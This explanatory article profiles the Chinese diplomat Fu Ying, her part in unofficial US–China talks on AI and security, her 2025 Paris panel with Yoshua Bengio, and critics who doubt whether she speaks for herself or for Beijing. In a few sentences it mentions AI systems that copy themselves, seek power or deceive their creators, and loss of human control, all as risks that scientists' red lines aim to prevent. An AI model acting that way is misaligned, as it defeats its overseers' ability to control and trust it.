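# Fu Ying's influence on US–China AI safety diplomacy, and her critics

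## Fu Ying's career and the unofficial US–China talks on AI

Fu Ying (born 1953) is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held regular unofficial talks on artificial intelligence and national security. Fu led the Chinese side when they started. The talks are between academics and former officials, but they attract attention because the two governments have had no working official channel on the subject for most of the years since. Observers disagree about how much Fu matters to the talks and whom she speaks for when she talks to foreigners.

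### Diplomat, legislator, think-tank chair

Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and worked mainly on Asia. She also spent a year with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia, and Tsinghua University describes her as China's first civilian peacekeeper. The Paris Peace Forum's 2023 speaker biography, *Fu Ying*, lists her later posts. She became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998 and head of the ministry's Asian department in 2000, then ambassador to Australia (2004–2007) and to the United Kingdom (2007–2009). From 2009 to 2013 she was vice minister of foreign affairs, responsible first for Europe and then for Asia.

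In 2013 she moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee until 2018. The committee reviews treaties and bills on foreign affairs and deals with foreign counterparts. According to Zhang (2018), *Veteran diplomat becomes NPC session spokesman*, she was also the legislature's spokeswoman at all five annual sessions from 2013 to 2017. In 2018 she became the committee's vice chair, a post that ended with the congress's term in March 2023. (Her biography on CISS's site, *FU Ying*, still lists it as current.) She therefore held a seat in the legislature when the talks with Brookings began.

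CISS was founded on 7 November 2018. One of its two declared objectives, restated in *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), is to follow changes in the world and offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. Like many Chinese think tanks, CISS advises the Chinese state as part of its work.

Fu was still active in October 2026, when she led the Chinese delegation to the Arctic Circle Assembly, a large annual conference in Reykjavík. CISS gave her title at the time as "Director", probably a loose translation, since the centre's director is the scholar Da Wei. China-US Focus, a website that publishes her articles, uses "Founding Chair". Her 2025 articles there were about fentanyl, peace in Asia and the Munich Security Conference. AI is one of several subjects on which she represents a Chinese view abroad, and in recent years it has not obviously been the main one.

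### What an unofficial channel can do

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, and they bind no government. Americans and Chinese have long held such talks on subjects other than AI. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner held the fifteenth annual meeting of a separate Track II dialogue on strategic security. Like the AI talks, it was off the record and included former officials.

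R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, that Track II offers time and deniability that officials lack. He said people inside government do not have the hours to hold long exploratory discussions or write a fifty-page study of every element of a problem, while outsiders do. Outsiders can also propose overlapping policies without committing anyone, because both governments can disown the result. Officials may adopt parts of a good idea and ignore a bad one. Edelman compared this with a UN expert group on cybersecurity he had served on, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore.

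He also said that a Track II can never claim better access than a Track I and can at most hope to contribute better ideas. Its members cannot make promises about what their armed forces are doing, or even describe it with authority. At a public webinar in January 2025, which Brookings published as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025), a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the war games for the talks, replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. She added, from the American perspective, that the United States had already published and publicly discussed its policies on military AI, while the dialogue's participants were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

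The unofficial talks stood in for official ones until the two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, four and a half years after the first Track II round. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called that meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast, saying the delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and the goals. The Biden administration did not manage to hold a second meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by members of the CISS project.

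### How the talks began

The fullest Chinese account comes from Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, who was present from the start and described how the talks began at the January 2025 webinar. In July 2019 CISS ran a special session on AI and its governance at the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference hosted by Tsinghua. Afterwards people from Brookings asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. (Her name is garbled in the automated transcript, but Xiao describes a former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, which is almost certainly Fu.) Both sides thought that AI could threaten peace and that the two leading countries should discuss it. The first round took place that October.

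By this account, the idea was American and Fu was the person to take it to. Two other people at the Brookings webinar described the talks' origins a little differently, though neither contradicted her. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, traced them to a conversation he had in the late 2010s with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. Chris Meserole, one of the people at Brookings who set up the dialogue, dated the start to "2018 or so" and described the thinking behind it.

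Meserole and his colleagues worried about an arms race. The program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players at the board game Go, years before most people expected it, and strategists in both capitals had begun to talk about AI in terms of military competition. The two governments had little trust in each other and hardly communicated about AI. Meserole said that if each built up its military AI while guessing at the other's intentions, misunderstanding could push them into a conflict neither wanted. The talks were limited to two countries because he believed useful norms on nuclear weapons had appeared first between the United States and the Soviet Union and then spread to other countries. He hoped norms on AI might do the same.

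### Fourteen rounds

The first three rounds lasted a day each. They took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, after the pandemic stopped travel, online in October 2020, according to *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Fu's co-author, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who once commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan, was then president of Brookings.

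By January 2025 the two teams had held eleven rounds, with a twelfth due in Munich the next month. The thirteenth took place in Dubai on 15–16 November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), and the fourteenth in Munich on 11–12 February 2026. Xiao and colleagues still counted fourteen in June 2026. The teams have met at least twice since February. CISS (2026) described a session in Geneva on 17 June as "intersessional", meaning between rounds. In late September members of the Chinese team went to New York for what CISS called Tsinghua–Brookings Track II dialogues but did not number. The teams had therefore held fourteen full rounds, possibly fifteen, by the end of 2026. Apart from the opening round in Beijing, the recorded in-person rounds have been in third countries.

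The agenda has changed a great deal since 2019 and 2020, when it was about weapons. Fu and Allen list four topics from that period: which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how to keep force proportionate and under human oversight, which data nobody should tamper with or use to train such weapons, and what part the two countries should play in making international norms. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that the two teams could say more exactly where a human had to be involved.

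By the Dubai round, the teams were working on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and on what each side means by "loss of control", the prospect of an AI system that its operators can no longer direct or stop. The Munich round three months later extended this work. CISS (2026) lists its topics as the misuse of AI by non-state actors, AI's effect on nuclear and biological security, and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Over forty people attended, up from just over thirty in Dubai.

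### How a round works

Meserole told the Brookings webinar that the organisers had agreed at the outset to keep the talks out of public view, so that nobody had to perform for an audience at home. He remembered the silence as lasting a few years, but Fu and Allen disclosed the talks' existence in print in December 2020, fourteen months after the first round. The discussions themselves have stayed private, and almost everything known about them comes from participants, who have an interest in their success.

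Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful were those on failure modes, the ways in which AI systems go wrong. He reasoned that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand how unreliable these systems can be, they will expect China to field them without proper safeguards, and will feel pressure to cut corners themselves so as not to fall behind. Chinese planners who think the same of the Americans face the same pressure. A memo in which the other side describes the failure modes correctly removes one argument for rushing. Meserole said the exchange helped participants answer those who wanted to move faster, but he did not say whether it reached the people who decide on weapons programmes.

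Schneider used scenarios to get participants away from their prepared talking points, starting with simple hypotheticals and moving on to full war games. The subjects included the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, disinformation, and the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, which the teams tried early and found they could discuss. Schneider made sure no scenario revealed which country had made the mistake, because an accident that could have happened to either side is easier to discuss than an accusation. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side of the game, so they had to work out together how to stop an escalation neither wanted.

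The two teams have also taken turns writing the scenarios. Schneider found this informative because each side chose different dangers. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, recalled that almost everyone in the games kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

Language was the other persistent difficulty. The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions for the main terms, so they set up a working group to write a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Xiao cited as a precedent the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers issued in 2022 after ten years of work. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through the working group in September 2023, said that agreement on wording was only part of the purpose. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", the requirement that a person should have a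 real say over a weapon's use of force, it also tried to find out why Chinese and American experts understood the phrase differently.

Meserole credited dinners and side conversations with helping to keep the talks going, and thought it lucky that the teams had met twice in person before the pandemic moved the talks online. Xiao described a pool of nearly thirty Chinese experts who do not all attend each round but meet among themselves between rounds. She also admitted that each new set of American sanctions made the talks harder to hold, and she judged the progress of the first five years to be real but limited.

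### Who pays and who leads

Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and Forrest's Minderoo Foundation, have funded the dialogue, according to the Brookings commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Fu and Allen named both as organisers alongside Brookings and CISS, and their joint article appeared in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Minderoo seems to have become the more important of the two. It was the only funder the American side thanked at the 2025 webinar, and that September it invited members of Brookings and CISS to a round table on military AI in New York, according to CISS (2025).

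Fu and Allen wrote in 2020 that they had helped lead the first three rounds. By January 2025, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, had led the American delegation for a couple of years. Hass moderates many of the dialogue's public events. Edelman, a Brookings fellow who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented the talks with Xiao on stage in Geneva in June 2026.

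Xiao's delegation in Geneva gives an idea of who takes part on the Chinese side. CISS listed three of its own people, along with academics from Peking University, Fudan University and the China University of Political Science and Law, and a former associate professor at the National Defense University, which trains China's senior officers. During the visit, the delegation met China's ambassador for disarmament, who briefed them on China's official position.

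Fu does not appear on that list or in CISS's notice of the Dubai round, where Da Wei and Kahl gave the opening remarks. She was in Munich in February 2026 for the Security Conference, and *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* summarises the impressions she later published. The fourteenth round had ended in the same city the day before the conference opened, but CISS did not record whether she took part in that round.

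## Why participants and analysts value her as a channel

Serving diplomats find it hard to think aloud with foreigners. If one of them suggests an idea about AI and weapons, the other side may take it for their government's position, and the diplomat's ministry then has to defend it or take it back. Academics can suggest whatever they like, but many have no way of getting an idea to anyone who could use it. The case for Fu is that, as a retired vice minister, she can talk to Americans without committing Beijing to anything, and she presumably knows whom to approach in her old ministry.

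In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass told Edelman that he had heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. Edelman, who takes part in the talks, answered with his points about time and deniability. He was defending the format and did not mention Fu. Still, deniability matters more with her than with a professor, because foreigners are more likely to mistake a former vice minister's remarks for official ones. She became easier to disown in March 2023, when her term in the legislature ended.

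It is harder to establish that ideas reach people in power through her. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership and advise senior party figures, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They consider Tsinghua especially well connected. CISS also advises the state, so a route exists. But no participant seems to have publicly described a specific idea that went from an American, through Fu, to a Chinese decision, and neither government would have much reason to publicize one.

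There is better evidence that she can bring people together. She led the Chinese scholars who went to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the introduction to Fu (2025), *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*. Well-known Americans have also sought her out. In her *South China Morning Post* op-ed, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalled that Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined a discussion of AI safety in Beijing in 2019. Kissinger said he was worried and asked for the Chinese view. She replied that the two countries should be able to keep AI under control if they worked together with the rest of humanity, but that if they used advanced systems against each other, the machines were more likely to win. This is her own account, but it fits the part she played with John Allen, whom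 Zheng, in *China-US relations*, quoted alongside her on how to avoid an AI arms race. Allen, a retired general who runs an American think tank, needs a Chinese counterpart of similar rank, and few former vice ministers have taken an interest in AI.

### A public speech and private conversations

Gregory Allen, an American analyst (not the John Allen of Brookings), gave an early outside assessment of her usefulness in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, attending AI conferences and meeting diplomats, heads of military research organisations and company executives.

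Allen concluded that Chinese officials had begun to worry about an AI arms race, and he opened that part of his report with a speech Fu gave in July 2018. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI posed a threat to mankind, and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. She added that China wanted a leading part in creating norms. Many Chinese diplomats and scholars from army think tanks told Allen much the same in private meetings. One official feared that governments would attack more readily if they risked machines instead of soldiers. A senior military scholar favoured something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and robotics, though he thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

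Fu's speech therefore reflected fairly well what other officials told a foreigner in private. She was still vice chair of the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee, so she was not yet a deniable channel. But her speech was a poor guide to what the army would build. Allen found that most of the leadership thought greater military use of AI was inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively. He did not take this as proof that the worries were insincere, since countries often lament arms races while taking part in them. He was more troubled by a Chinese paper submitted to the UN in April 2018, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have had no effect.

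### Her part in China's AI safety network

The most favourable judgement of Fu by outside analysts comes from Singer and colleagues, who count her among the influential "policy entrepreneurs" (people who promote an idea for years and look for openings to get it adopted) behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The other two they single out are Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and research centres, presented in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer and colleagues based their account of it on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

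They think the experts in this group are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and may be influencing the leadership. As evidence, they point to a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns the whole group rather than Fu in particular, and the leadership had other sources of advice on AI.

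They call Fu the network's "clear public champion", citing her remarks in Paris and the op-ed, in both of which she called the network equivalent to other countries' institutes. They acknowledge that she does not appear on its website and that they infer her close connection from the op-ed. They also credit her with leading the drafting, by 2019, of AI principles that included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable.

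Their history of the network's origins contains little about her before Paris. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Over the following months rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the title, and in September Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the UN with a version of the network's name on it. At the launch, Xue introduced the network and Yao gave the keynote, while Fu spoke at a different event, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Fu may have done a good deal in private, but the published evidence suggests she was a spokeswoman for the network rather than a founder.

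Speaking for CnAISDA was much of its work in 2025, when it had no staff or budget of its own and existed mainly to represent China abroad. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several of the summit's side events, described it as a loose network without a secretariat that was unlikely to test AI models in the near term. Later that year, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and colleagues called Fu CnAISDA's primary public spokesperson and one of China's most prominent diplomats, but judged that the body had so far taken little substantive action on the gravest risks.

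In Paris in February, Fu said that the network had government support. When Concordia AI reported on the launch, no government representative had publicly endorsed the network. By the time of the later article, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had confirmed the backing. Foreigners who believed Fu therefore had accurate information before the government confirmed it publicly, though other leaders of the network had told them the same thing.

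### The Paris panel with Yoshua Bengio

Fu's remarks in Paris also got more attention because she shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had led the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveyed the risks of advanced AI and had 96 expert contributors. The panel took place on 10 February 2025 at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the summit.

The fullest independent account is the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Fu began by thanking Bengio for the "very, very long" report, and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages. She also explained that China had called its own body a network because there were already lots of institutes and it wanted to stress collaboration. The BBC described this as "a dig" at the name of the AI Safety Institute. CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks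 on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the same point as her answer to a question about why China had no such institute, which would make it an explanation rather than a dig.

Fu and Bengio did disagree about open source, which means publishing an AI model so that others can inspect it and build on it. Fu argued that this was the most effective way to keep AI from causing harm, because more people could find faults and fix them. She said the big companies' lack of transparency "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that open source also left the technology wide open to misuse by criminals. But he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek, the Chinese AI assistant that had just become a worldwide success, than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI does not publish.

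Both can be right, because publishing a model helps honest researchers find its faults and also helps criminals use it. The question is which effect is larger, and neither offered a way to measure this, at least in the published accounts. Fu's position also suited Chinese industry, which mostly favours open source, according to her op-ed.

CISS called the exchange a "lively discussion" and left out the joke. In its account, Fu praised Bengio's report, said it had received much attention in China, and quoted a sentence from it that she found thought-provoking. Fu herself wrote only that Bengio "had reservations" about open source. Both accounts present his point about misuse fairly, but they make his concession broader than the BBC did. The BBC reported that he compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT, while the Chinese accounts say he admitted in general terms that open-source architecture makes problems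 easier to identify. Without a transcript, it is hard to know which is closer to what he said.

The Chinese versions are also less critical of China. The BBC quoted Fu as saying that "risky stuff occurs" when development is rapid, and that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". In the CISS version, she makes the same point less bluntly, saying that risks and challenges have emerged as AI has spread and that they urgently need regulation and technical solutions. People who want to know how senior Chinese figures see their own industry would learn more from what she said on stage, which is a good reason to meet her in person.

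The story of a quarrel still spread. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, which relied on the BBC for Fu's words, described a "testy exchange" in which the two traded barbs. Zhao's news report for the *South China Morning Post*, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, instead led with Fu's call for the two countries to cooperate and her doubt that they would.

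Fu and Bengio argued in Paris about one way of making AI safer, but "clash" seems too strong a word. They already agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and both had signed two joint statements in the previous year, according to the website of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, they endorsed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that can copy themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies.

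### What AI safety researchers have said about her

These signatures are the closest thing to a view of Fu from most of the prominent Western researchers who have dealt with her. Bengio does not appear to have published an assessment of her after Paris. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped found the meetings, also signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and both he and Fu attended the next meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. The organisers listed "Madame Fu Ying" there among the "distinguished governance experts", but that is a courtesy from the hosts, and signing the same text as someone does not amount to an opinion of them. At the end of the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, but IDAIS does not credit Fu with arranging this. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS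 London Declaration* (2026), about the fifth meeting, does not mention her, though it names only a few of those present.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has supported talking to Chinese experts. In spring 2026 he joined Xue and Zeng in a Capitol Hill discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, the newsletter Pekingnology reported. Fu did not take part, and Tegmark's attendance is not evidence of what he thinks of her.

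Specialists on China have mostly treated her as a source. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter *ChinAI*, devoted an issue to one of her essays, and Singer and colleagues cite it for the 2019 principles. Concordia AI summarised her Paris remarks without judging them. Ding and Concordia AI evidently thought English-speaking readers should know what she was saying.

Other Chinese figures may now come to mind before Fu. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, collected Chinese statements in favour of cooperation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It quoted Xi Jinping and other officials, as well as Yao, Xue and Zeng. From CISS, it quoted Xiao Qian but not Fu.

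## Whether she speaks for herself or for Beijing

Americans who talk to Fu have to guess whether she is speaking for herself or passing on what the Chinese government would like them to believe, because a good diplomat sounds much the same either way. The best-known argument about this followed an article that mentioned AI only once, in a list of global problems near the end.

### The *New York Times* article

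In *Cooperative Competition Is Possible Between China and the U.S.*, Fu (2020) proposed that the two countries manage their rivalry as "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition. *The New York Times* published the article on 24 November, three weeks after the US presidential election. Fu wanted strategic talks between the two armed forces and joint work on vaccines and climate change. She also accused Washington of bullying the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and told the US not to challenge China over Taiwan.

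In The New York Times newsletter *China makes its first move* (2020), Kathleen Kingsbury, who then ran the paper's opinion pages, explained her decision to publish Fu's article. She called it the only official statement the Chinese government had made so far on Joe Biden's election, beyond "the usual platitudes". She described Fu as "much more important than her titles convey" and "generally considered a moderate".

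Kingsbury had some grounds for the word "official". Caixin's *Senior Chinese Diplomat Calls for China-U.S. ‘Cooperative Competition’* (2020) reported that Fu was then a vice chair of the legislature's foreign affairs committee, and that her proposal matched the congratulatory message Xi sent Biden the next day. She may have known what Xi was about to say. But Xi called for cooperation without confrontation, which Chinese diplomats had recommended for years, so she could have written the article without guidance. Neither Kingsbury nor Caixin reported that the government had asked her to write it.

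The *Times* gave her legislative post in its note on the author. Three weeks later, the biography under Fu and Allen's essay on the AI talks omitted it. It described her as the chair of CISS and a former vice minister, so readers would have thought she was retired, like her co-author. The omission may have been for brevity, and the post was no secret. Still, one of the people leading these unofficial talks held a state office concerned with foreign affairs.

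Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, objected to calling Fu a "moderate". His comment appears in MacroBusiness' *Fu Ying might be the most dangerous woman in China*, an attack on Fu by the Australian commentator David Llewellyn-Smith. Bishop asked who considered her a moderate and what the word could mean in Xi's Communist Party. Having met her once, for tea in 2018, and read her writings, he did not understand why anyone would call her moderate in the Western sense. He also expected China to try to sway American opinion, partly through think tanks, now that Biden had won.

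Whether Fu is a moderate matters because of an argument about American policy. Some people think a less hostile approach would strengthen Chinese leaders who want to play a constructive part in the world. Bishop wrote in Sinocism that he had reluctantly come to doubt this, since under Xi the Chinese side takes restraint as further evidence of American weakness. He was writing about the leadership in general, but if he is right, the United States has little to gain from softening its approach to help Beijing's moderates, whether or not Fu is one.

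Llewellyn-Smith went further. He had owned *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, when Fu was ambassador to Australia, and found her "smooth as silk" in person. He wrote that all diplomats lie and that she does it better than most, and concluded that "Nobody as senior as Fu Ying is moderate in Xi's China." But if her rank alone proves she isn't moderate, nothing she says or does could count as evidence either way. Bishop's narrower point is stronger, and it may not contradict Kingsbury, because Fu could be mild by the standards of Chinese officials and still hold views that few Americans would call moderate.

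Other critics focused on the article itself. Brotherton-Bunch (2020), in *The Five Most Egregious Things in the NYT Op-ed*, written for an American manufacturing lobby, called the article "misleading propaganda". CCAS, an Indian think tank, complained in *Former Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Fu Ying Writes Op-Ed* that Fu had "predictably" taken care not to fault China in any of the disputes. This is nearly true. She accepted that American companies had legitimate concerns about intellectual property, and that China's growing navy had put some pressure on the United States in the western Pacific. But she added that China was already working hard on intellectual property, and she moved quickly from China's navy to American naval activity near territory that China claims.

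### What she has written for Chinese readers

Fu's writing for readers at home gives the sceptics better evidence. On 2 April 2020 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published her essay on raising China's discourse power, meaning its ability to get its account of events heard and accepted abroad. The term seems to date from the late 1990s, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022). Xi takes discourse power very seriously. Ohlberg's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023) quotes him telling a Party conference in 2015 that backward countries get beaten, poor ones go hungry, and those without a voice get scolded. He thought China had basically solved the first two problems but not the third.

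Fu's answer was to bring in more people. *Shape global narratives for telling China's stories* (Fu 2020), an English text published later that month, closely follows the passages that Bishop translated from the *People's Daily*. In it, she argued that official and diplomatic channels were not enough, praised Chinese academics and business people for helping to promote the country's diplomacy, and wrote that a country with real influence is good at "using both its own microphone and the microphones of others". The English text is a little softer than the Chinese. It has "actively increase China's voice" where Bishop's translation has "actively fight for the right to speak internationally".

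*The New York Times* is a very good platform for reaching the public, and a sceptic could say the same of Brookings. The timing also fits this sceptical view. In August 2019, between the forum in Beijing that led to the AI talks and their first round, Fu gave a speech in Yinchuan on international communication. She quoted Xi's remark that "the ability to communicate equals the ability to influence", according to CISS's *Fu Ying Attends The 6th Seminar On International Communication In Yinchuan* (2019).

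In her 2020 essay, Fu wrote that successful persuasion needs facts, that hollow declarations convince nobody, and that China should learn from its audience's reactions. None of this is advice to deceive foreigners, and most foreign ministries would agree with it. But she also counts scholars' dealings with foreigners as part of the state's effort to be heard, which ought to interest her American partners.

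In June 2020 she published an essay of nearly 13,000 characters in *China Newsweek* that is harder to reconcile with what she told Americans. In the passages Bishop translated, she wrote that, as China sees it, Washington had never stopped trying to overthrow socialist rule in China. Five months later she told readers of the *Times* that China had no need to worry about the United States changing the Chinese system. Both statements could be sincere if she expected the attempts to fail. The June essay was also more than a tirade, since its title asked whether the two countries could compete in a healthy way. But it gave her Chinese readers a much darker picture of American intentions than her American readers would have guessed.

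She also chooses carefully which foreigners to talk to. In a 2024 piece for a Party outlet, she recalled an Australian journalist whose published interview called her a "stubborn communist". Since that interview, she has checked interviewers' backgrounds and screened them for anti-communist bias, according to Semafor's *Chinese diplomat calls media ‘biased’* (2024). Many public figures do something similar, but the screening makes friendly interviews with her weak evidence of how she answers hostile questions.

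### Her positions beside official policy

Readers can compare her statements on AI with the government's from the same time. The two should match closely if she only passed on policy, but if she has opinions of her own, she should sometimes disagree with the government or take a position before it does.

Fu's clearest departure from Beijing's official wording is on autonomous weapons. China's 2018 paper to the UN had backed a ban, though one that would have had little effect. In her half of the December 2020 essay, Fu wrote that a global consensus on a total ban would be hard to reach and that "militarization is all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to make countries keep such weapons within existing international law. Her view was consistent with what Gregory Allen had found most of China's leadership believed.

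She was also fairly early. Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* records that China's position paper on regulating military AI came out a year later, in December 2021. Recent official statements sound more like her essay than like the 2018 paper. Wang's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said in November 2026 that AI and unmanned systems could keep the peace or make conflicts worse, depending on whether people use and govern them responsibly.

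On American technology restrictions, by contrast, Fu's position is hard to distinguish from the government's. In 2020 she wrote that Washington's national-security argument against Chinese companies seemed hypocritical to the Chinese. In Paris in 2025, she complained that US efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026) reports that Xi again objected to the "overstretching" of national security in July 2026. A month earlier, China's ambassador in Washington had warned against a new "iron curtain" in AI, according to TMTPost's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域* (2026).

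She also follows government policy on the United Nations. Her main example in Paris was a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. Two years later, Fu Cong was still presenting the UN as the place to settle major questions of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). The government now has a second channel, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs invited all countries to join in July 2026.

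Fu and the government both favour open source, but for different reasons. In Paris she told Bengio that it made AI safer, a view she attributed to Chinese academics and companies. The foreign ministry argued in July 2026 that open models lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026). By Fu's own account, the head of China's main scientific association had called for open-source development in May 2023, so she did not invent the policy. The emphasis on safety may have come from AI laboratories.

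She has mostly added detail to an official principle on human control of AI. The government's 2017 AI plan already called for "safe, controllable" systems. Three years later she wrote that countries should set a threshold for human involvement in the use of AI-enabled weapons, and that human commanders should keep the initiative. Foreign Minister Wang Yi restated the general principle in October 2026, telling two American visitors that AI's development should remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

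Wang also told them that the United States and China had the capability and the responsibility to govern AI together. Fu had said something very similar seven years before, at the November 2019 forum with Kissinger and Schmidt (Fu, 2020, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*). She said that the United States led in AI innovation and China came next, so the two had a greater responsibility to think about the future. She asked whether they would work together or use the technology to weaken and even harm each other. By September 2026 Fu Cong was telling Phoenix Television that the two countries had no choice but to cooperate, because AI concerned humanity's survival (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *事关人类生存，中美必须在AI问题上合作*).

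Officials may not have got the idea from her. AI became much more capable in those seven years, which gave them reason enough to worry. Kissinger was also urging the two countries to discuss AI, and he had better access to Chinese leaders than most foreigners.

She seems to have published little on AI in 2026. Her comments in *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* were about the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. She thought his courteous speech sent Europe the same message as JD Vance's harsh one the year before. Official language on superintelligence has meanwhile moved beyond hers. In 2019 she treated it as common knowledge that superintelligence was a long way off. After Xi and Trump met in September 2026, the American side used "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in describing the results of the visit. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson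 said that China respected the American wording (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026).

She can be franker in person than in print. In Paris she said that China's fast progress was "full of problems" and, Zhao reported, that "many are not optimistic" about the two countries working together on AI. Neither remark amounts to dissent, but a spokesperson reading from a script would probably not have mentioned China's problems in front of foreigners.

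Her essay on major-power responsibility, which she wrote after September 2025, is at the other extreme. She begins its last part by crediting Xi's diplomatic thought with guiding China's responsible approach to AI, then lists the government's committees, initiatives and regulations without mentioning any shortcomings. But she criticizes the American administration, and she faults Kissinger's book on AI for drawing too heavily on Western history.

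### Influence work and the need for official trust

Research on Chinese influence work explains why a retired diplomat might behave like this without being told to. Ohlberg told the commission that Xi has made raising China's voice abroad a duty of the whole Party, not just the propaganda department. She added that Party-controlled bodies oversee exchanges that China describes as "people-to-people". China Brief's *The Party's One-Way Approach to People-to-People Exchanges* gives examples in which Chinese organisers screened participants for correct political views and briefed them before they travelled, while the Americans they met held a wide range of opinions, including criticism of their own government.

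Ohlberg does not mention Fu in explaining how this works, and the China Brief article names neither her nor CISS. The article's examples are educational and cultural exchanges, and the AI talks differ from these in important ways. Brookings asked for the talks a year before Biden's election, so they were not part of the campaign Bishop expected after the election. Foreign foundations have also paid for them. But outsiders do not know what instructions, if any, the Chinese participants receive.

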